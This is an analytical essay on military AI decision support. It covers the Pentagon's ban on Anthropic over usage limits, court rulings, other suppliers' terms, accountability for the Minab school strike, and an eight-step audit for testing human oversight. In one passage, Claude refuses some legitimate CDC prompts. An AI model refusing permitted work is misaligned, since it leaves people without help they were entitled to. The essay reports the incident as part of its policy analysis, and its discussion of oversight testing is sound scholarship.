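The argument from reaction time also doesn't apply as easily to strikes. A parked launcher may stay where it is for hours, and staff had selected the school in Minab before the war began. A mobile launcher may leave its tunnel, fire and disappear within ten minutes, which is a fair reason for faster approval. But an officer can use several of those minutes to check a second source, which the crew of a ship under attack cannot do.

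### What the nuclear commitments leave open

Nuclear weapons are the one area where most of the governments that have them have ruled out the last steps from advising to acting in advance. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan as having said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. North Korea and Israel, which doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, are not on the list.

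These commitments are political statements, and no outsider can inspect a country's command system to see whether it keeps them. A new government can also change them. Guidance accompanying a Biden memorandum of October 2024 barred American agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June memorandum rescinded the earlier one "and associated guidance", which presumably includes that ban. The public text of Trump's memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though the older American pledge may still stand, and a classified annex or a later policy may have restored the ban.

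A government can keep its pledge of human control and still use software for everything that comes before the decision. Jensen and colleagues note that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach a leader. Suppose a system wrongly reports an incoming attack and offers a president three responses, all of them nuclear. The president has a few minutes to decide and no other source of information. If he picks one, his choice meets the standard of human control in most such pledges, although he had little more independent information than the crew that shot down the Tornado.

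The pledges also don't cover conventional strikes that could start a nuclear war. If the launchers on the northern shore belonged to a nuclear-armed state and carried nuclear warheads, a drone could still destroy them with a conventional missile. The commander who set the standing permission might not have known that any launcher in the marked area was nuclear.

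## Who sets the limits on a model's military use

A government limits its own use of a model when it promises to keep people in control, and the company that builds the model can set limits too. In February 2026, a dispute over two of Anthropic's limits led the Pentagon to ban the company, whose model Claude powered Maven's language functions. Anthropic would not let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept a supplier that ruled out any lawful use.

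Neither restriction applies when a system recommends a target and a person approves it, so American missiles would still have hit the school in Minab even if both sides had gotten everything they asked for.

### Contract, training and platform

Suppose a supplier doesn't want its model to strike the launchers on the northern shore without a person's approval. The supplier can ban such strikes in the contract, train the model to refuse them, or rely on the platform to hold every order until an officer clicks to approve it.

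| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Supplier and customer, by agreement | The supplier may never learn of a breach |
| Trained refusals | The supplier, by training a new model | The model can't tell what will happen to its answer |
| Platform permissions | The customer and the company that runs the platform | They can loosen a permission without telling the model's supplier |

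For Claude, the two restrictions were in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what a supplier can see on a classified network, based on an Anthropic executive's declaration that the government did not rebut. Once the Pentagon has installed Claude, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. If an officer broke the usage policy, the company would probably learn of it from a whistleblower or news reports.

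Trained refusals work without anyone watching, but they depend on what the model can infer from the prompt. "Rank these three launchers by threat" looks the same whether an officer will read the ranking or a drone will attack whichever is ranked first. Training is therefore a poor way to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. It works better for requests the model can recognise from their wording, such as a recipe for nerve gas, though even then it may refuse people with legitimate reasons to ask. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners later resolved the problem.

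Only the platform can reliably hold an order at headquarters until someone approves it. The Pentagon and Palantir control the approval setting, so a model supplier that wants human approval depends on them to keep it on.

### From partnership to ban

Anthropic's partnership with Palantir brought Claude onto classified networks in November 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon recorded no security concern about these limits, and had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

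The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's contracts for AI services.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers from its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude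 was a danger to national security, even though the second implied that it was essential.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Both gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch suppliers.

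The war with Iran began the following morning. American newspapers reported that Central Command used Claude in the opening strikes, though no official seems to have confirmed this on the record. Such use would not have broken the order, because the six months had just begun.

On 2 March Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a memo calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days.

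### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March. Each law had its own process for court challenges, and the company won one case and lost the other.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit (appeals court) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Risk covered | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
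| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Reason for the exclusion | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | A serious error | A harmless error |

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, held that a company "manipulates" a model when it trains restrictions into it, whatever its motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On this reading, almost any safety training could count as a supply-chain risk if the customer dislikes the result.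 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for restrictions it built in openly.

The evidence for this risk is rather weak. In March Michael told the California court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he left that claim out of his next declaration, and the government now argues that Anthropic could tamper with a future version before delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version, although tests could miss a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. Tests of any supplier's model have the same limitation, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box".

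The appeals court also cited two incidents. In one, Claude refused requests at an agency, presumably the CDC, which was not using the version built for national security. In the other, the court had evidence that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would breach its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This may be the incident described in the California ruling, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a contractor, and Amodei then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

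The courts also disagreed about the motive. The Pentagon had demanded the lawful-use clause months before the quarrel became public, and Hegseth's ultimatum was about that clause, which supports the appeals court's view. But the Pentagon could have responded to a refused contract term by buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. The Pentagon probably wanted another supplier because Anthropic refused the contract term, and probably went much further out of anger at the company's public statements.

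Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision seems to have become public by early December.

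For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but the California injunction blocks the wider ban. The 180 days ran out on 1 September, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all use. No official seems to have publicly confirmed that Claude is gone from every classified system. Michael celebrated the September ruling, writing that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". In April, after an early defeat in the same case, Anthropic said its focus remained on "working productively with the government", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

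### Whether a supplier may refuse a lawful use

The core of the government's case is that voters can remove a president who misuses force but not the chief executive of an AI company. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Trump or Hegseth. A company with different politics could refuse to let its model help defend an ally. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer would have to know which model she was using to know what she could ask it to do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses the operational uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

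Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic had offered exceptions as a concession, but they would be of little use in an emergency like the one in the strait, where the warship's crew has 83 seconds before a missile hits and could not make that call.

Limiting a model to "lawful" uses is a weak restriction because it excludes little. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons bans no type of weapon, and the Pentagon can revise it. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. If so, a use can be lawful simply because Congress has not yet addressed it.

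Anthropic's strongest argument is more technical than political. A manufacturer that rates its crane for 20 tonnes can refuse to certify it for 30 without taking command of the building site. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing military operations. The tests of models in simulated crises support him to some extent, because a model that changes its recommendation when someone reorders the options should not have sole charge of a weapon.

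The crane comparison works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but even a model that is competent at surveillance could be dangerous because of what a government does with it. That is a political judgement, and Anthropic also defended both restrictions by citing its "deeply held values". The company has every right to refuse a sale on those grounds, but it has a weaker claim to control what an existing customer may lawfully do.

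Others think neither side should decide. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief in support of Anthropic, has argued that Congress should write the rules for military AI. A statute would bind every supplier and survive a change of defence secretary, and voters could hold members of Congress responsible for it. But passing one would be slow, and Congress, which is still trying to obtain the report on the Minab strike, may not be well placed to supervise a classified model. People who oppose all AI targeting complain that Anthropic's restrictions were too narrow to matter much. The company says it never objected to a particular military operation, and its terms allowed the military to use Claude to help choose targets as long as a person approved them.

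### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It published excerpts at the end of February and an amendment in early March. Google has not published its agreement, but the technology news site The Information reported some of its terms in April. According to press reports, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, agreed in February to lawful use on classified systems. The text of that agreement is not public.

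| Subject | OpenAI (published excerpts) | Google (as reported) | SpaceX/xAI (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance | "Not intended for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Not intended for" them without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
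| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps control | Google helps adjust them at the government's request | Not public |

OpenAI's clause on weapons adds little to the Pentagon's own rules. It applies only where law or policy already requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve every strike. OpenAI says the agreement fixes today's rules, so that a looser directive later would not loosen the contract. This is an advantage if a court would enforce it.

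The word "intentional" also leaves room for incidental collection, because an analyst who collects thousands of Americans' messages while following a foreign suspect may not intend to watch any of them. Google's reported wording is even weaker, since "not intended for" describes a purpose and may not forbid anything.

OpenAI puts more trust in technical arrangements. Its model runs only in the cloud, and cleared OpenAI employees help oversee its use. This would keep the model off a drone's onboard computer, but the model could still be used in headquarters software that sends a drone an order after a 60-second countdown, because that software can also run in the cloud. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the business to OpenAI, but outsiders can't check the arrangement themselves.

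### Dependence on one model

Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks, and by most accounts its model, Claude, was still the only one there when the dispute began. The Pentagon therefore kept using Claude at the start of a war even though it had declared the model an unacceptable risk. A headquarters that depends on a single model has lost some of its authority to refuse it. A commander who doubts the model's summaries can ignore one, but he can't easily switch the model off if his headquarters no longer has the people or habits to work without it.

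According to press reports, recertifying military systems with a different model takes 12 to 18 months, but the removal order allowed about six. If those reports are right, an office that follows the order must either go without a language model for at least half a year or use the new one before testing is finished. In a war, the second seems much more likely.

Test results from the old model are not much help in judging the new one. Models differed widely in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, so a change of supplier can change the advice even if the screen looks the same. Analysts also can't rely on what they learned about the old model's mistakes. Someone who knew that it tended to confuse two Iranian ports will check the new model for that error, when it may get dates wrong instead.

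Even a new version from the same supplier is a new model, because Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then test the replacement on prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers.

Proper testing takes more expert time the more often models change. Suppose a headquarters uses a model for 40 kinds of task and wants experts to judge 50 answers for each, at ten minutes per answer. That takes 333 hours, or about seven working days for six experts. This is manageable once every two years. But if Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models meant a new one every month, the six experts would spend about a third of their working time on tests.

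A second approved model on the same network would make the headquarters less dependent on a single model. The headquarters could compare the two models' answers before a crisis, and would still have one if it turned the other off. But it would have to test both, and they may share some mistakes. The agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI should help, provided the headquarters keeps two models in working order rather than coming to depend on a different one.

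A headquarters may also depend on a model without knowing it. Trade associations told the California court that products their members sell to the government contain work produced with Claude. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, which suggests that it could not tell from its own records which of them were. If a contractor's mapping tool or translation service contains a faulty model, an officer who has stopped using that model directly may still be reading its output.

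## Who is answerable for a decision made with AI support

Suppose an officer approves a strike because a contractor's translation tool got one word wrong. The officer can blame the analyst, the analyst can blame the tool, the contractor can blame the model inside it, and the model's developer can blame the way the contractor used it. Under the law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and the people who plan and order an attack have their own duties. The law provides much less recourse against anyone further back in the chain, and even a case with a strong legal basis can fail for lack of evidence.

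### What the law requires before a strike

The main duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, they must cancel the attack.

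Article 57 doesn't mention software, so its duties are the same whether a person or Maven proposed the target. They require whatever checking is "feasible", which Britain and several other states take to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A ship's crew with 83 seconds before a missile hits therefore has to check less than staff who have had a target on file for years.

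AI can therefore raise the legal standard as well as put pressure on it. Comparing old and new satellite pictures of 1,000 targets by hand may be impracticable in the last two days before a war. If software can do it overnight, the check becomes feasible, and a commander will find it harder to defend skipping it. The functions that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab school strike may have raised the standard for later strikes in this way.

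Lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. At Minab, the database label "naval facility" would help the defence. The remarks an analyst logged in 2019 would weaken it only if the people who planned the strike could reasonably have found them.

Article 36 requires a state that acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would be illegal. Whether this covers decision support is disputed. A screen that displays options does not seem to be a weapon, but a way of choosing 1,000 targets a day could be called a method of warfare. The review examines a system's expected use before it enters service, so it would not have revealed that one building had become a school. The review would also soon be out of date if the model changed every month.

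About 175 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. All three are bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law.

| Duty | Britain, France, Germany, Ukraine, Russia, China | United States, Israel, Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Verify targets and take feasible precautions | Treaty (Article 57) | Custom |
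| Review new weapons | Treaty (Article 36) | Disputed as custom; the US does it under its own policy |
| Prevent and punish subordinates' crimes | Treaty (Articles 86 and 87) | Custom |

### From the database to the president

For an American strike, the realistic consequences differ a great deal along the chain.

| Who | What they could realistically face | What a case would need to show |
|---|---|---|
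| Owner of the data | Reprimand or dismissal | Who knew the entry was old and had the job of correcting it |
| Model developer | A contract claim, or a fraud claim if it lied about tests | The model's saved output, and test results the company held back |
| Platform supplier | The same | The specification, and what its employees told users |
| Analyst | A charge of dereliction of duty | Which sources procedure required, and which the analyst opened |
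| Legal adviser | Military or professional discipline | The facts the adviser received and the advice that followed |
| Approving commander | Dereliction, or a war-crimes charge | What the commander knew, and which warnings he dismissed |
| Political leader | Congress and the voters | Orders on pace and staffing, and warnings about their effects |

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the closest precedent for the case in the first row, because it also began with an outdated database. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims, and nobody stood trial.

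Suppliers have strong protection in American courts. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the U.S. government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992 because American law bars suits against the government over wartime combat, and the court extended that protection to the manufacturers. Relatives of the children killed in Minab would meet the same obstacle if they sued Palantir. The families of the Iranian passengers eventually received $61.8 million under a 1996 settlement between the two governments, in which the United States did not admit liability.

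A plaintiff would also have to find out which model was involved. Most accounts of the Iran war mention only Claude. But Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The officer made the declaration in June 2026, in a lawsuit against xAI. Grok's contribution could have been anything from ranking targets to editing a memo.

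Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, in British targeting doctrine, a lawyer advises whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser advises whether it should. The lawyer depends on facts that other people supply, so legally correct advice on a supposed naval facility can still help to kill a class of schoolchildren. There is no legal test for the policy adviser's question. If a lawful strike turns an ally against the war, that is a political failure, and only politicians answer for it.

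A president is the hardest person in the chain to prosecute in domestic courts. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have immunity for at least their core official acts, which probably covers most orders in a war. Demanding an overwhelming first day of war isn't a crime anyway, though it may be why others had too little time to verify.

### The UN finding on Minab and Lamerd

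A UN fact-finding mission has applied some of these rules to the opening strikes on Iran. On 17 September 2026 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in its attacks on the school in Minab and a sports centre in Lamerd. It found both attacks indiscriminate.

"Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for such missions. It requires enough reliable information for a careful person to believe that something happened. A criminal conviction needs far more, proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Criminal Court uses the same words for issuing an arrest warrant. The finding is therefore a serious reason to investigate, but should not be reported as a verdict. The 18-page report isn't binding, although Hindustan Times notes that it could eventually support a case in an international court.

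The mission concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target at Minab went beyond negligence. The United States struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This describes recklessness but doesn't identify who was aware. A finding against a state may require only that the awareness existed somewhere in the organisation, but a criminal conviction requires one person who both knew of the risk and went ahead. The analyst in 2019 knew the site had changed but didn't order the strike. The commander who approved it may not have known about the change, unless the dismissed warnings that CNN's sources describe had reached him.

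The mission's account also differs from the one American officials have given anonymously. The mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the officials describe an old entry for a naval building. Both may be true, since a commander might well visit a naval building. But an attack on a particular man calls for checking that he is there that morning, and anyone who looked at the site then might have seen children arriving.

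The attack in Lamerd damaged the sports centre, a school and homes, and killed or injured 22 civilians. Hindustan Times, which counts all 22 as killed, describes a weapon that scattered tungsten pellets. Its use raises the question of whether the duty to choose suitable weapons was met. Maven recommends weapons, among other things, but no published evidence shows that it recommended this one.

The Straits Times' account of the findings doesn't mention AI, and the mission's reasoning doesn't depend on whether AI was used. Anyone who orders a strike without adequately verifying the target breaks the same rule, whether the target came from Maven or from paper files.

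American officials have said their operations follow the law of armed conflict. Central Command said in March that it launched no strikes into Lamerd that day. Donald Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, which may be true but does not rule out recklessness.

A trial is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept its jurisdiction for this war, but that would also expose Iranian officials, whom the same mission accuses of crimes against humanity. The court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so recklessness would probably not be enough for a conviction, although the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians.

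### Whether AI leaves a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can control or predict their behaviour well enough to deserve the blame for it. Robert Sparrow similarly argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, it seems unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine.

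The usual answer is that commanders remain responsible whatever tool they use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," as Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

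The reply is sound for states. A government can't escape responsibility for an unlawful strike by showing that software proposed it. The reply is also stronger for decision support than for Sparrow's autonomous weapon, because with decision support a person chose the target.

It is less convincing about individuals, partly because "command responsibility" is a narrower doctrine than it sounds. It makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes that he knew, or had reason to know, his subordinates were committing. This requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software can't be that subordinate. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, the doctrine doesn't apply, and a prosecutor has to prove what the commander himself did wrong.

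Suppose the strike on the launchers in the strait, in the earlier example, kills a family in the warehouse next to them. The analyst is answerable if she ignored a required check, but if the commander told her to skip it, he is. If the supplier hid a test in which its model missed occupied buildings, it should be answerable, though the courts may protect it. If everyone checked carefully and the family arrived ten minutes before the strike, perhaps nobody deserves punishment. Terrible outcomes like this happened in wars long before AI.

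Responsibility is hard to assign when the analyst thought the software had checked the warehouse, the lawyer thought the analyst had, and the commander relied on both. Each belief may have been reasonable. This can happen with paper files too, but software makes it more likely because a clean screen looks like a completed check. Some staff at Central Command apparently made this assumption about Maven before Minab.

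Sterz and colleagues' conditions of oversight help explain why "the commander is responsible" can be legally correct but morally inadequate. A commander who approves a line of text in ten seconds has the causal power they require but little of the knowledge. He may still deserve blame for agreeing to work that way, and so may the superiors who set the pace. Organisations therefore create most of the responsibility gap, and they can close much of it by assigning each check to a named person before fighting starts.

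### Evidence that stays inside the Pentagon

A clear rule is of little use if investigators can't find out what happened. Just Security argues that the old forms of responsibility still apply to decisions made with AI, but that these decisions are harder to reconstruct when operators never learned how the system reached its recommendation.

Nobody can reliably reconstruct a language model's advice by asking it again, because the answer may change, as it often did in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. The Pentagon is also removing Claude, so the version that officers used in February may no longer be available on its networks. Anthropic can't help, because it never saw the prompts. Unless Maven or its users saved the prompt, the answer and the model's version, nobody can confirm or disprove an analyst's claim that the system described the building as empty.

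Lack of storage does not justify failing to keep records, since a page of plain text for each of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran would take up about 40 megabytes, less than many short videos. The records could reveal sources and methods, which is a better reason for not publishing them, but they can still be kept in secret. Secrecy leaves nearly all the evidence with the institution under suspicion. In a civil case, the government can also ask the court to exclude evidence as a state secret.

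Congress has gotten few answers. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target, whether a human had verified it, and whether AI had a part in legal determinations, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Hegseth's assurance that humans make the decisions doesn't answer these questions. Hindustan Times, relaying Bloomberg, reports that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. More than nine months later, the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry.

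Delay can end a case. American military law normally allows five years to bring a charge such as dereliction of duty. For anyone who failed to pass on the 2019 remarks about Minab, that period ended in 2024, before the mistake had hurt anybody. The period for charges over the strike itself ends in February 2031.

The Pentagon's inspector general examined the programme to protect civilians and described it as largely "inactive". ProPublica's *Amid Mounting War Casualties, Pete Hegseth “Defunded and Impeded” Efforts to Protect* reports that ten Democratic lawmakers cited the inspector general's report in a letter to Hegseth and said the cuts to the programme might break federal law. Congress had required a centre for civilian protection in 2022. If the lawmakers are right, the cuts may be easier to prove than anything about the strike, because budgets and staff lists document them.

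### What Congress may change

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Adam Schiff's bill would make a designated commander legally answerable for each attack or for a whole class of attacks. Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. Schiff's bill addresses the problem of shared assumptions more directly, but allowing a designation to cover a whole class of attacks is a large loophole, because one officer could be the designated commander for all 1,000 targets on a first day without having studied any of them.

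The Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill includes parts of several other bills, and the House wrote its own shorter version (Just Security; Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

| | Senate committee's draft | House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting | A new Directive 3000.09 that also covers AI meant to support, recommend or materially influence decisions on force |
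| Responsibility | A clear, accountable human chain of command | The Pentagon writes the rules |
| Records | Data and logic behind target selection | The Pentagon writes rules on auditability and traceability |
| Failures | A repository of incidents and near misses | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |

The House draft addresses decision support more explicitly, but the Senate draft is more demanding. A record of the data and logic behind each target would have been very useful after Minab. But the Senate draft's central phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", requires less than it suggests. Commanders must understand the context, ensure that the system complies with the law, and be able to supervise it, intervene or stop it. An order that goes out after a 60-second countdown could meet those requirements. Small Wars Journal (2026) expects Kelly's amendment to stop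 the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain. That seems optimistic, because a person who only watches the countdown is still part of the chain.

Neither draft specifies how much time or independent information a reviewer must have. Both chambers also largely let the Pentagon decide what counts as "appropriate" human judgement. One critic of an earlier bill told Responsible Statecraft that the word "appropriate" was a loophole. The Senate draft assigns the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang.

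By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over money and Iran. If the final text omits the AI provisions, they will probably return. Jack Reed, who co-wrote much of the Senate language, is in line to chair the armed services committee in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

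On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body with no power to write legislation, held a hearing in Washington that dealt directly with decision support. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon or a supplier. The witnesses could warn that human approval may be too weak a safeguard, as Oliverio reported, but the people who know how approval worked in Iran weren't there to answer questions.

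### Talks, declarations and the EU's exemption

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN treaty on particularly harmful conventional weapons. Their group of experts was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so any participating state can block an agreement. Its mandate doesn't cover Maven as long as an officer selects each target, so even a treaty that banned autonomous weapons completely could leave the ninety-second review unchanged. The UN General Assembly opened a wider discussion in December 2024 with a resolution on AI in the military domain, but its resolutions on such matters don't bind states.

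The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It calls for auditable methods and for training that teaches users a system's limits and reduces automation bias. Such training might have taught staff at Central Command what Maven did not check. But the declaration is voluntary and has no inspectors, and victims can't invoke it in court.

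The EU's AI Act is binding law with large fines, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, so it does not cover NATO's version of Maven. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe still has duties under the Act for its civilian product, such as documenting how it works, and some of that documentation might later help an investigator. It is less clear whether the Act covers a foreign ministry's use of the same model to draft sanctions, because not all diplomacy is national security.

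## How to test whether human oversight works

Most laws and bills on military AI call for human control without giving an auditor any way to measure it. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is more specific, requiring testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour by an AI system. But it excludes generative AI, including language models, until the procedures for testing it mature. The manual could therefore cover the yellow boxes that Maven's vision models draw, but not a summary or proposed course of action written by a language model.

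Better rules may take a while. The Department of Defense's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods for assessing such systems as "still emerging". In June 2026, government auditors warned that the push to field weapons faster could outpace the Pentagon's independent test office, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). For now, a headquarters that relies on a language model has to design much of the test itself.

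Suppose the headquarters watching the strait receives 240 proposals a day and has ten reviewers, who each have six hours a day to review them. An auditor could test its oversight in eight steps. The hours given for each step are rough estimates of staff time for a headquarters of that size.

| Step | Choice to make | Staff-hours | Sign of failure | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map where the system selects, ranks or discards | How far back to trace | 30 | Nobody can say where a report went | Expert judgement alone |
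| 2. Check the age and origin of the data | Maximum age for each kind of data | 17 | No date of last human verification | The Minab case |
| 3. Confirm an independent source | Which sources count | 20 | Both sources go back to one entry | One experiment, on an AI reviewer |
| 4. Measure minutes per decision | Which tempo to test | 40 | Reviewers catch fewer errors as the queue grows | Indirect, from medicine |
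| 5. Insert seeded errors | How many, and how hard | 38 for 50 errors, 225 for 300 | Missed errors, or many sound proposals refused | Airport and medical studies |
| 6. Vary the wording and repeat runs | Which changes shouldn't matter | 7 | The advice changes anyway | Tests of models |
| 7. Try to stop the process | Who may stop it | 10 | Staff ask for permission first | Expert judgement alone |
| 8. Inspect the logs | Which past decisions to reconstruct | 20 | An outsider can't tell what the reviewer saw | Expert judgement alone |

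With 50 seeded errors, all this takes about 180 staff-hours, as much as the ten reviewers spend on three days of proposals.

### From the map to an independent source

The auditor can start from one finished proposal and work backwards to find what the software removed at each stage. For the strike on the launcher, this includes the vehicles that scored too low to get a yellow box, the reports ranked below the one on the launcher, and the options the system never listed. She should then work forwards, picking a few reports that arrived overnight and following each until it reaches a person or disappears.

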